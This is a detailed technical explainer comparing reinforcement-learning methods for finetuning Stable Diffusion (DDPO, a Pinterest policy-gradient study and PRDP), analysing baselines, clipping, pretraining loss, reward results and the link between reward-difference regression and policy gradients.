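How much this matters depends on how far apart the prompts' averages are compared with the spread within each prompt. If the two averages were 0.20 and 0.21, the choice of prompt would account for only 20% of the variance. We can't tell from published figures which case is closer to reality. Wu and colleagues found a gap between photo and concept-art prompts, but they averaged over 800 prompts of each kind, and individual prompts surely differ by more.

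Noise can reverse training as well as slow it, because most random changes to the weights of a working image generator make its images worse. If the noisy part of each update is large enough, the model drifts, its images deteriorate, and it has only those worse images to learn from in the next round.

### DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts

The prompts in the Google experiment came from the HPDv2 training set. Deng and colleagues finetuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4's denoising network, separately for the HPSv2 and PickScore rewards. They ran DDPO for 1,000 rounds with 512 reward queries per round, the same budget as their own method, PRDP, which trains the model to predict differences in reward.

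Each round of DDPO drew 512 prompts at random, so a prompt came up about once every 200 rounds, or about five times in the whole run. Deng and colleagues consider this too few to estimate the prompt's expected reward. The old scores would also be out of date because they came from earlier versions of the model. When DDPO has too few scores for a prompt, it uses the average over all 512 prompts in the round, which it did almost always on this prompt set.

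The finetuned model generated irrelevant or low-quality images, and sometimes meaningless noise. On 500 of the training prompts, it averaged an HPSv2 score of 0.2464, compared with 0.2685 for the original model. It also scored below the original on all five sets of unseen prompts, with the largest drop on photo prompts, from 0.2750 to 0.2093. In the PickScore run, the score fell from 0.2092 to 0.2032 on training prompts and from 0.2172 to 0.1780 on photo prompts, but rose slightly on concept art and paintings. PRDP raised both rewards on every prompt set.

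DDPO had worked well in the same team's small experiment, raising HPSv2 from 0.2855 to 0.3398 on 45 animal prompts in 100 rounds. That experiment generated more than 1,100 images per prompt. The large run generated ten times as many images overall but did far worse.

#### Removing the per-prompt baseline from a small run

To test their explanation, Deng and colleagues repeated the 45-prompt experiment without per-prompt normalisation, and training became unstable. They also removed clipping, which made DDPO unstable on both the small and the large prompt set. Stable training therefore requires clipping, but clipping alone is not enough on the large set.

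The harm the shared baseline did on the animal prompts is a little surprising, because those prompts differ only in the animal and their average scores probably lie closer together than those of 100,000 varied prompts. The reason may be that the images for such a simple prompt also differ little from each other. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) compared DDPO runs on animal prompts and on more detailed prompts, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageReward. With the detailed prompts, the reward varied more within each prompt and improved faster. If HPSv2 behaves the same way, even small differences between animals could make up much of the advantage's variance. Deng and colleagues do not report either variance, so this is a guess.

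The ablation is good evidence that DDPO, as they ran it, depends on per-prompt normalisation. It is weaker evidence about the large run, where they present the link as a conjecture. They did not report the direct test, which would be to restore a per-prompt baseline on the large prompt set and see whether training recovers. That test would not have needed more reward queries, because DDPO could have divided its 512 queries per round as PRDP did, among 64 prompts with eight images each. Eight fresh images are enough for a rough average. DDPO instead used 512 prompts with one image each, so the two methods also differed in how many images of the same prompt the model could learn from at once.

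### The Pinterest study

Zhang and colleagues considered the same problem and chose the shared baseline. Running statistics for each prompt are impractical, they argue, when the prompt set has no fixed size. They instead normalised each reward with the mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$ of its training batch:

$$A=\frac{r(x_0,c)-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

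The main run used ImageReward as the reward and 1.5 million distinct prompts from DiffusionDB, with 2,000 of them held out for testing. The base model was Stable Diffusion v2, generating images of 512 × 512 pixels on 128 A100 graphics processors. A round of training went as follows:

1. The current model generates 2,048 images in 50 denoising steps each, and ImageReward scores them.
2. The program picks 5 of the 50 steps at random.
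3. For each of these steps, it makes one clipped policy-gradient update using all 2,048 images. The clip range is 0.0001, the same as in the original DDPO.
4. It also trains the model on real captioned images with the ordinary denoising loss.

The captioned images come from a set of 12 million web images with a LAION aesthetic score of at least 6. The full training objective combines the policy-gradient objective with this pretraining loss, weighted by $\beta$. The added loss is meant to keep the model from over-optimising the reward. The reward levelled off after about 1,000 rounds, or 12.1 hours.

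#### Comparison with four other methods

Zhang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion v2 on the same prompts with four existing methods. Two of them, ReFL and DRaFT, use the reward model's gradient. The third, RAFT, repeatedly generates images with the current model, keeps those with the highest rewards (one in 24 in this study) and trains on them as ordinary data. The fourth, reward-weighted finetuning, used only images generated by the original model.

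| Model | ImageReward, DiffusionDB | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Aesthetic score, DiffusionDB | Training time | Rank by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (v2) | 0.170 | 0.414 | 5.783 | – | – |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 0.731 | 5.918 | 12.1 h | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 0.624 | 5.821 | 33.8 h | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 0.632 | 5.645 | 8.4 h | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 0.832 | 5.845 | 6.9 h | 4 |
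| RAFT | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5.881 | 5.5 h, diverged | 5 |

Human raters compared images from the policy-gradient model and the original model on 300 prompts from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts, with five raters per pair. They preferred the policy-gradient model's images 80.3% of the time. Their instructions gave more weight to realism and beauty than to the match with the prompt in most cases, so the result reflects how the images look more than whether they show what the user asked for.

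ReFL reached by far the highest ImageReward score, but the raters ranked it fourth. Its images had too much detail and high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods with access to the reward model's gradient find its errors more easily. Comparing ReFL with the policy gradient doesn't test this well, because ReFL also raised the reward much further. DRaFT is a closer match, since it reached nearly the same reward as the policy gradient and raters ranked it lower. But the DRaFT run also had no pretraining loss, trained only small add-on matrices and passed the gradient through a single denoising step, so access to the gradient is not the only difference.

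The pretraining images were filtered with the LAION aesthetic predictor, so training on them may raise the aesthetic score even without the reward. DRaFT is the only method in the table that did not train on these images, and the only one whose aesthetic score on DiffusionDB fell below the original model's.

Policy gradient training raised the ImageReward score by 0.317 on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of more than 1,600 difficult prompts in many categories, none of which came from DiffusionDB. That is about half of the 0.675 gain on held-out DiffusionDB prompts, so much of the improvement carried over to prompts of a different kind, at least as measured by the scorer used in training.

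#### Objects the model had not trained on

In a separate run, the reward was an object detector's average confidence that each object named in the prompt was present. Zhang and colleagues listed 532 common objects and set 82 aside for testing. They joined pairs of the other 450 with one of five phrases, such as "next to" or "beside", to make more than a million prompts like "an apple next to an avocado".

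| Model | Objects in training | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original (v2) | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| RAFT | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| Policy gradient | 0.221 | 0.231 |

The policy gradient more than doubled the score, and the gain was as large for new objects as for familiar ones. This suggests that the model learned something general about including both objects, rather than improving on each object separately. Reward-weighted finetuning gained more on the familiar objects. The test is narrow, because the new prompts follow the same sentence patterns and the same detector scores the images. The reward also doesn't depend on where the objects are, so an avocado above an apple scores as well as one beside it. With a confidence of only 0.231, many images may still be missing an object.

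#### A reward for a set of images

Stable Diffusion tends to draw people with light skin, especially in some occupations. No single image can show this bias, so Zhang and colleagues defined a reward on sets of images. For each of 128 prompts in a round, the model generated 16 images, and a classifier sorted the people in them into four skin-tone categories. If $p_a$ is the share of images in category $a$, the reward is minus the distance from an even split:

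$$r=-\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(p_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 when each category has four images and 0.866 when one category has all 16. All 16 images receive the same reward.

The training prompts were automatic captions of 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest, filtered to remove captions that mention race or ethnicity. The distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453 on portraits of 100 occupations, and from 0.576 to 0.498 on 200 prompts describing people with random objects. The policy gradient did better than RAFT on both sets, but only slightly on occupations, where RAFT reached 0.464.

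#### Three rewards at once

Zhang and colleagues also trained one model on all three rewards. In each round, they updated it separately for each reward, using that reward's own prompts, and then updated it with the pretraining loss.

| Training reward | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object detection (higher is better) | Skin-tone distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original v2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
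| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on a single reward had side effects. The model trained on ImageReward became less diverse in skin tone than the original, and the model trained on diversity lost most of its ImageReward score. The joint model improved on the original in all three respects. Zhang and colleagues report that it kept over 80% of the specialised models' performance, but that figure compares final scores, which include what the original model could already do. Measured as a share of each specialised model's improvement over the original, the joint model kept 84% for ImageReward, 77% for skin tone and only 66% for object detection. This is still a good result for one model, although it lost a noticeable part of the gain in composition.

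### Which difference between the studies mattered?

No known experiment varies either set-up one element at a time on a prompt set of this size, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the most useful evidence comes from a failure at a smaller scale. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) used DDPO to finetune Stable Diffusion v2, the same base model as in the Pinterest study. Their reward was VQAScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

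With 1,600 training prompts, the average score on those prompts fell from 66.87 to 65.70. With 5,600 prompts from another collection, the score on that collection's validation prompts was essentially unchanged, at 69.20 before training and 69.05 after.

| | Deng and colleagues (DDPO) | Anil and colleagues (DDPO) | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v2 | Stable Diffusion v2 |
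| Training prompts | over 100,000 | 1,600 | 1.5 million |
| Images per round | 512 | 32 | 2,048 |
| Images in total | 512,000 | 16,000 | about 2 million |
| Protection against drift | clipping | clipping | clipping and pretraining loss |
| Reward after training | lower | slightly lower | much higher |

Anil and colleagues also tried to fix DDPO on the 1,600 prompts. With a batch-wide baseline and a clip range of 0.1 or 0.2, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, but the reward improved little. Combining the penalty with a running baseline for each prompt gave the smoothest training, but the reward still rose only modestly.

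These results fit the variance argument, since a per-prompt baseline made training steadier, but they also suggest that the baseline was not the main thing missing. The team's version of PRDP, which needs no baseline because it compares only images of the same prompt, did not produce a significant improvement either. The reward was learnable, because ordinary finetuning on the best 10 of 100 images for each prompt raised the score to 70.51. Something else in the DDPO and PRDP runs probably held them back. Anil and colleagues suspect that their PRDP runs did poorly because they trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The collapse happened with a clip range at least a thousand times wider than in the original DDPO, and may have had little to do with the baseline.

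#### The base model, the reward and the prompts

The base model is the least convincing explanation. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion did not save DDPO in the runs by Anil and colleagues.

The rewards and prompts seem a more likely cause, because a shared baseline does more harm when average scores vary more from prompt to prompt. The Pinterest run didn't include HPDv2's photo captions, so its prompts may have had more similar averages, relative to the spread of scores within each prompt. Measuring this would take only a few images for each of a few hundred prompts and no training, but neither team published such figures.

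#### The pretraining loss

Deng and colleagues mention the Pinterest study only briefly, as a proposal to stabilise large-scale training with the pretraining loss. There is good reason to expect this to help: if noisy updates change the model in random directions, most of which damage its images, then regular training on real images should repair some of the damage. NVIDIA later gave a more formal argument for DDRL, a method that also combines a reward with the ordinary diffusion loss on data. In theory, the best model under its objective samples from the data distribution, reweighted towards high rewards. The loss on data therefore acts much like a KL penalty, but it keeps the model close to a set of real images instead of to the model before finetuning. Anil and colleagues prevented the collapse with a KL penalty, which is further reason to expect the pretraining loss to help.

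The evidence from the Pinterest study is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without the pretraining loss and compared its images with those of the full method after the same number of rounds. Without the loss, the images were grainier and less realistic, but the researchers do not describe anything like the irrelevant pictures and noise in the Google run. They show only sample images, and no reward curve. The pretraining loss clearly improved the images, but it is an open question whether training would have collapsed without it.

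#### Batch size

The Pinterest run averaged over four times as many images per round, which should help if noise from a shared baseline is what ruined the Google run. But in the example with averages of 0.20 and 0.30, the shared baseline increased the variance 26-fold, and four times as many images would offset only a small part of that. A fourfold batch would fully compensate only if the variance between prompts were at most three times the variance within them.

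The Pinterest run's advantage in batch size is also smaller than it looks. Each denoising step contributes its own noisy term to the gradient, so the number of image–step pairs is a fairer measure than the number of images. The Pinterest run used 5 steps from each of 2,048 images, or 10,240 pairs per round. If the Google run trained on all 50 steps, as the original DDPO does, it used 25,600 pairs per round and should have had a less noisy gradient by that measure.

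The learning rate may matter more than the batch size, because small steps let the noise of successive updates average out. Zhang and colleagues used a low rate of 0.000002. Deng and colleagues list learning rates for PRDP but not for DDPO, and the lowest PRDP rate is 0.000007.

#### Images per prompt

It is uncertain how many images each prompt received in Pinterest's ImageReward run. The appendix gives the number of images per round as 16 × 128, which matches 16 images on each of 128 processors, but it does not give the number of prompts. If every image had its own prompt, 1,000 rounds would produce about 1.4 images for each of the 1.5 million prompts. In the skin-tone run, each round also had 2,048 images, with 16 for each of 128 prompts. If the ImageReward run was organised in the same way, it used at most 128,000 prompts before the reward levelled off, which is less than a tenth of the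 full list and close to the size of the Google prompt set.

Generating 16 images of one prompt would reduce the noise only if the baseline used them. If each processor generated 16 images for one prompt and normalised the rewards among only those 16, the "per-batch" baseline would be a per-prompt baseline, and the two studies would agree.

The skin-tone run makes this unlikely. All 16 images for a prompt had the same reward in that run, so subtracting their average would have given every image an advantage of zero, and the model could not have learned. It did learn, so the average must have covered several prompts. If the ImageReward run used the same code, its baseline was also shared across prompts, and a policy gradient can improve a model on a large prompt set without a separate baseline for each prompt.

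## How does predicting reward differences replace the policy gradient?

Proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP) improved the model on the same 100,000 prompts where DDPO failed. It uses the denoising trajectories of two images generated from the same prompt to predict the difference between their rewards, then adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Because it only compares images from the same prompt, it never needs a prompt's average score.

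This regression is closely related to the policy gradient, although Deng and colleagues present it as an alternative. With the settings of the large run, its update is, up to a constant factor, a policy gradient whose baseline is the average score of a prompt's eight images. The grouping of images by prompt is therefore a more likely reason for PRDP's success than the regression itself.

### From the objective to a squared error

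The derivation starts from the usual objective, with the KL penalty on whole trajectories. Write $\bar x$ for the trajectory $x_{0:T}$. For each prompt $c$, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\bar x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\bar x\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)\big].$$

Suppose first that the model could represent any distribution over trajectories. The best one is the original model with each trajectory's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

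$$\pi^*(\bar x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

The normaliser $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that $\pi^*$ is the optimum, solve this definition for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(c)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\bar x\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi^*(\bar x\mid c)\big].$$

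The first term does not depend on the weights. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the earlier example, 90% of the model's images for a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the other 10% earn 3. The higher-reward images make up 45% of the optimal model's output when $\beta=1$ and 86% when $\beta=0.5$.

The formula is not directly usable, because $Z(c)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over everything the original model could generate for the prompt. Rare images with very high scores dominate that average when $\beta$ is small, so a few samples give a poor estimate. Taking logarithms isolates the problem:

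$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\bar x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)}=\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta}-\log Z(c).$$

The unknown term depends on the prompt but not on the image. For two trajectories $a$ and $b$ of the same prompt, it cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\bar x^a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^a\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(\bar x^b\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x^b\mid c)}=\frac{r(x_0^a,c)-r(x_0^b,c)}{\beta}.$$

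A program can compute the corresponding log-ratio for the model in training. With Gaussian steps, it is a difference of squared distances:

$$\hat r_\theta(\bar x,c)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\bar x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\bar x\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The log-ratio is positive when the finetuned model's means lie closer to the recorded steps than the original model's means do. PRDP minimises the squared error between the two sides of the equation:

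$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\hat r_\theta(\bar x^a,c)-\hat r_\theta(\bar x^b,c)-\frac{r(x_0^a,c)-r(x_0^b,c)}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The cancellation comes from DPO, the language-model method behind Diffusion-DPO. DPO's training data shows only which of two answers people preferred, so DPO trains the difference of log-ratios as a classifier. PRDP has a score for each image, so it can also use the size of the gap between two scores. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change PRDP's loss, which suits reward models trained on comparisons because their scores have a clear meaning only within one prompt.

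### What zero loss would guarantee

Deng and colleagues prove that the loss is zero for every prompt and every pair of trajectories if and only if $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. The derivation above shows that $\pi^*$ gives zero loss. Conversely, if the loss is zero, then $\hat r_\theta(\bar x,c)-r(x_0,c)/\beta$ equals some $f(c)$ that depends only on the prompt. Then $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)\exp(f(c))$, and because probabilities sum to one, $\exp(f(c))$ must be $1/Z(c)$, so $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

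The objective with the trajectory penalty is a lower bound on the objective with the penalty on finished images. The two penalties differ only if finetuning changes the relative probabilities of trajectories that end in the same image. $\pi^*$ multiplies the probabilities of all such trajectories by the same factor, so the two objectives are equal at $\pi^*$. The bound becomes a limitation when the model cannot represent $\pi^*$, which is usually the case.

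#### The starting noise

One obstacle is the starting noise. Under $\pi^*$, noise samples that tend to lead to high-scoring images are more common than under the original model. But finetuning changes only the denoising steps, so the sampler still draws $x_T$ from the same Gaussian.

Suppose, in an extreme case, that the starting noise alone determines the reward, with half of all noise samples always leading to images with a reward of 0 and the other half to images with a reward of 1. With $\beta=1$, 73% of the optimum's images would have a reward of 1. If the noise stays fixed, the best solution to the penalised problem is to leave the model as it is, at 50%, because all images from one noise sample have the same reward and favouring some of them gains nothing.

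*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias and shows that it disappears if the sampler is memoryless, meaning that the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. A sampler achieves this by adding enough fresh noise in the early steps to erase all trace of the starting noise.

DDPM sampling, the noisy step-by-step procedure that PRDP uses, is memoryless in the limit of infinitely many steps, meaning that the final image doesn't depend on the starting noise. With 50 steps, a little dependence may remain, though probably not enough to matter much. Dependence is a far more serious problem for DDIM and standard flow-matching models, where the starting noise completely determines the image. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) identifies flow matching as the case with the largest bias.

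#### The shape of the steps

The Gaussian steps are another restriction. Under $\pi^*$, the distribution of the next state is the original Gaussian multiplied by the expected value of $\exp(r/\beta)$ from that state onwards. The product is a Gaussian of the same width only if the logarithm of this factor is nearly linear across the width of the step. This holds for extremely short steps, but it is doubtful for 50 steps and a small $\beta$, because a small $\beta$ makes the factor change steeply.

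### A round of training

Each of the large run's 1,000 rounds went as follows:

1. The program saves a snapshot of the current weights and draws 64 prompts at random.
2. The snapshot generates eight images for each prompt in 50 steps, with a guidance weight of 5, and the program records every trajectory.
3. The reward model scores the 512 images.
4. The program forms all 28 pairs of each prompt's eight images and computes the squared error of each pair, 1,792 in total.
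5. It makes one gradient update on the average error and discards the images.

Using pairs adds almost no computation, because the program computes one log-ratio per trajectory and subtracts them to compare trajectories. Unlike DDPO, however, the method must keep the original model in memory and run it on every recorded step to compute these log-ratios.

A thousand rounds of 64 prompts make 64,000 draws. If the draws are independent, as in the published algorithm, the run used only about 48,000 different prompts, fewer than half of the 107,515 in the set. DDPO used 512 prompts per round, enough to cover nearly the whole set.

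#### The proximal part

Without a limit on the size of updates, the regression is unstable. In a run on the animal prompts, images for "A painting of a deer" quickly turned into meaningless noise. Deng and colleagues therefore clip the log-ratio at each denoising step, much as PPO does. If $\hat r_{\theta,t}$ is the contribution of step $t$, the clipped version is

$$\hat r^{\text{clip}}_{\theta,t}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\hat r_{\theta,t},\ \hat r_{\text{old},t}-\varepsilon,\ \hat r_{\text{old},t}+\varepsilon\big),$$

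where $\hat r_{\text{old},t}$ is the value under the snapshot. The program adds up the clipped contributions, computes a second squared error from them and uses the larger of the two errors as the loss.

Suppose image $a$ has the higher reward, so the difference in log-ratios needs to rise. As it rises, the unclipped error falls. Once every step has passed its limit, the clipped error stays constant and is larger than the unclipped error, so the pair no longer affects the weights. If the difference falls instead, the unclipped error is larger, and its full gradient pushes the difference back up.

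#### One pair with the published settings

Let the two images score 0.30 and 0.28. The large run used $\beta=3\times10^{-6}$, so the target is

$$\frac{0.30-0.28}{3\times10^{-6}}\approx 6{,}667 .$$

To reach it, the model would have to make the better trajectory about $10^{2895}$ times more likely relative to the worse one than it was originally. The clip range was $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Over 50 steps, a trajectory's log-ratio can therefore move by 0.005 within the limits, and the difference between two trajectories by 0.01. (The published code averages the log-ratios over the steps instead of adding them, which makes the mismatch another 50 times larger.)

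The model therefore could not reach the target value in one round. In practice, the target sets the direction of the update and the relative weight of the pair, so a pair with a reward difference of 0.02 gets twice the weight of one with a difference of 0.01.

Training stops before reaching the optimum, which is fortunate because, with such a small $\beta$, the optimal model would put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring images the original model can produce, including any that score highly because of errors in the reward model. The zero-loss theorem shows the direction of training, but we can infer little from it about the trained model. The penalty matters much more in the aesthetic-score run with $\beta=10$, where a difference of half a point gives a target of only 0.05.

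### The policy gradient inside the regression

When the targets are much larger than the log-ratios, the loss turns into a familiar update. Let one prompt have $B$ images with rewards $r_i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(\bar x_i\mid c)$. Ignoring the log-ratios, the gradient of the loss summed over all pairs is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

Multiplying out the sum and collecting the terms for each image gives

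$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)=B\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the $B$ images. The right-hand side is $B$ times the REINFORCE update with the group's mean as baseline. For example, with rewards of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, the first image wins its two comparisons by 0.02 and 0.04, which add up to 0.06. That is three times its advantage of 0.02 over the mean. The middle image wins one comparison and loses the other by the same amount, so its gradient gets no weight.

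The log-ratios need not be negligible for this to work. Keeping them, the exact gradient without clipping is

$$-\frac{2B}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[(r_i-\bar r)-\beta\big(\hat r_i-\overline{\hat r}\big)\Big]g_i ,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the log-ratio of image $i$ and $\overline{\hat r}$ the average over the group. This is the same policy gradient for the reward $r-\beta\hat r$, which includes the KL penalty. In the large run, log-ratios would have to differ by more than 3,300 to cancel a reward difference of 0.01. The penalty was therefore negligible at the start. How large it became is unknown, because Deng and colleagues do not report the log-ratios.

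They do not derive this link either, but other papers contain versions of it. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same calculation for language models. They measured log-ratios against the current model instead of the original one, so the log-ratios are zero at the first update and the penalty term disappears.

The idea appeared earlier in statistics, where *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) studied fitting one distribution to another by minimising the variance of their log-ratio. PRDP's loss is a multiple of that variance, with $\pi^*$ as the target distribution. $Z(c)$ drops out because, for a given prompt, it only adds a constant to the log-ratio, which doesn't change the variance. *VarGrad* proves that on samples from the current model, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the KL divergence,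 up to a constant factor. PRDP's first update after fresh sampling therefore points, on average, in the same direction as a policy gradient on the original objective.

The very large constant $2B/\beta$ probably had little effect on step size, because Deng and colleagues limited the gradient norm to 1 and used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

#### Where the two methods differ

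When the program reuses a batch for several updates, a policy gradient needs importance ratios because the images no longer come from the current model. The regression works without them because the equation it fits holds for any two trajectories, whichever model produced them. This is Yao and colleagues' main argument. In their language-model experiments, clipping also mattered much more for stable training than the importance ratios did.

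*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the program solves the regression properly before drawing new samples. It uses the same pairwise loss but measures each log-ratio against the latest model. The paper shows that one step of a standard least-squares algorithm on this loss gives the natural policy gradient, which limits how far the model's distribution moves rather than its weights. In that update, each image's partner supplies its baseline.

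REBEL's reference point moves with the model, so nothing ties the model to the original one. If each round solved its regression exactly, the exponential factors would multiply across rounds and the model would keep concentrating on the highest-scoring images. PRDP's optimum, by contrast, stays the same throughout training.

PRDP's large run made only one update per round, so it gained little from this flexibility. It differed from the DDPO run mainly in its baseline, which came from images of the same prompt, and its weak KL penalty. Deng and colleagues did not compare the regression with a policy gradient that groups images in the same way.

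The closest thing to such a test comes from language models. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts and used GPT-4 to judge its summaries against human ones. With REBEL, which uses two samples per prompt, the model's summaries won 78.1% of the comparisons. A policy gradient that takes its baseline from the other samples of the same prompt won 74.2% with two samples and 77.9% with four. The policy-gradient figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may have affected the comparison. Still, the results suggest that the regression has at most a modest advantage once both methods compare answers to the same prompt.

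### The scores

PRDP and DDPO scored similarly on the 45 animal prompts. PRDP raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.2855 to 0.3471, compared with 0.3398 for DDPO. In a separate run on PickScore, PRDP raised the score from 0.2179 to 0.2700, and DDPO reached 0.2664. In these runs, each round used 32 prompts with 16 images per prompt, and PRDP made ten updates per round. Deng and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so PRDP's small lead may be due to chance.

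The methods performed differently on the large prompt set. Each score below is an average over 64 images per prompt, and separate models were trained for the two rewards.

| Prompts | HPSv2: original | HPSv2: DDPO | HPSv2: PRDP | PickScore: original | PickScore: DDPO | PickScore: PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 training set (500 prompts) | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
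| Pick-a-Pic test | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 | 0.2082 | 0.1992 | 0.2344 |
| HPDv2 animation | 0.2737 | 0.2673 | 0.3223 | 0.2111 | 0.2077 | 0.2450 |
| HPDv2 concept art | 0.2656 | 0.2558 | 0.3175 | 0.2062 | 0.2125 | 0.2441 |
| HPDv2 painting | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 | 0.2059 | 0.2124 | 0.2448 |
| HPDv2 photo | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 | 0.2172 | 0.1780 | 0.2387 |

PRDP's gains on unseen animation, concept-art and painting prompts were about as large as on the training prompts, or larger. This is less surprising given that the unseen prompts come from the same pipeline as the training prompts. Also, if about half of the training list never came up during the run, about half of the 500 "training" prompts in the evaluation were also new to the model.

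The gain on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts was 79% of the gain on training prompts for both HPSv2 and PickScore. The gain on photo prompts was 83% of the training gain for HPSv2 and 65% for PickScore.

#### Three rewards in one sum

Another run trained on Pick-a-Pic's own prompts and used the sum of ten times PickScore, twice HPSv2 and 0.05 times the LAION aesthetic score.

| Prompts, all unseen | Original | PRDP | Gain |
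|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic test | 2.888 | 3.208 | 0.320 |
| HPDv2 animation | 2.927 | 3.296 | 0.369 |
| HPDv2 concept art | 2.877 | 3.264 | 0.387 |
| HPDv2 painting | 2.883 | 3.274 | 0.391 |
| HPDv2 photo | 2.984 | 3.214 | 0.230 |

The model gained less on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts than on three of the HPDv2 sets, even though it had now trained on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The smaller gain on Pick-a-Pic in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that training transfers poorly between prompt sources. Pick-a-Pic prompts may leave less room for improvement as measured by these scorers.

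Deng and colleagues report only the weighted sum, so the contribution of each reward is uncertain. Most of the 0.32 gain must come from the two preference models, because the aesthetic score would have to rise by more than six points to produce it alone. Together, the two single-reward models' gains on the Pick-a-Pic test set would add about 0.34 to the sum. The joint run's gain is close to that, which suggests that the rewards did not conflict much.

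#### The scorer that trained the model also graded it

All of these results score a model by the reward it trained on, and there are no human ratings. The tables show that PRDP reliably raises this reward, including on new prompts. The evidence that people would prefer the images consists of the published samples, in which PRDP's images have more vivid colours and more detail than the original model's and still show what the prompt describes.

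DDPO's failure does not depend on the choice of scorer in the same way, because a method that lowers the reward it optimises has clearly gone wrong.

### Clipping and fresh images

Deng and colleagues summarise the effect of clipping in four comparisons:

| Method and prompt set | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO, 45 prompts | Unstable | Stable |
| DDPO, over 100,000 prompts | Unstable | Unstable |
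| PRDP, 45 prompts | Unstable | Stable |
| PRDP, over 100,000 prompts | Unstable | Stable |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The paper lists one gradient update per round for the large run. At that update, the weights still equal the snapshot's, so every log-ratio is in the middle of its clip range and clipping cannot change the gradient. Yet training without clipping was unstable. "One update" may mean one pass through the round's images in several smaller batches, similar to DDPO's four. The weights would then change before the later batches, and clipping would have an effect. The paper does not say this, so anyone reproducing the run would need to find out.

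The clipping limits could easily take effect in the small run, because it made ten updates per round with a much tighter clip range of $10^{-6}$.

On the animal prompts, training on fresh images also worked better than training on a fixed collection. The regression is valid for any pair of images, but a small loss on a fixed collection shows only that the model predicts reward differences correctly for the images in it. The model may still predict them poorly for images that the original model rarely made and the finetuned model makes often.

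Gao and colleagues put a number on this for REBEL. After $T$ rounds with an average squared error of at most $\epsilon$, the best model so far falls short of any chosen comparison model by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of the comparison model's probability to the probability under the distribution that supplied the training data. The regression can therefore yield a good model despite some error, provided the data cover the outputs the comparison model is likely to produce. If the data come from the original model and the comparison model is $\pi^*$, then $C$ is the largest value of $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(c)$. When $\beta$ is small, this value can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

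### Evidence from other groups

No other team appears to have published a rerun of PRDP on 100,000 prompts. The closest attempt, by Anil and colleagues on 1,600 prompts, was unsuccessful. They did not train the full weights, so their failure is only weak evidence against the original result, but it does show that the loss alone does not guarantee success.

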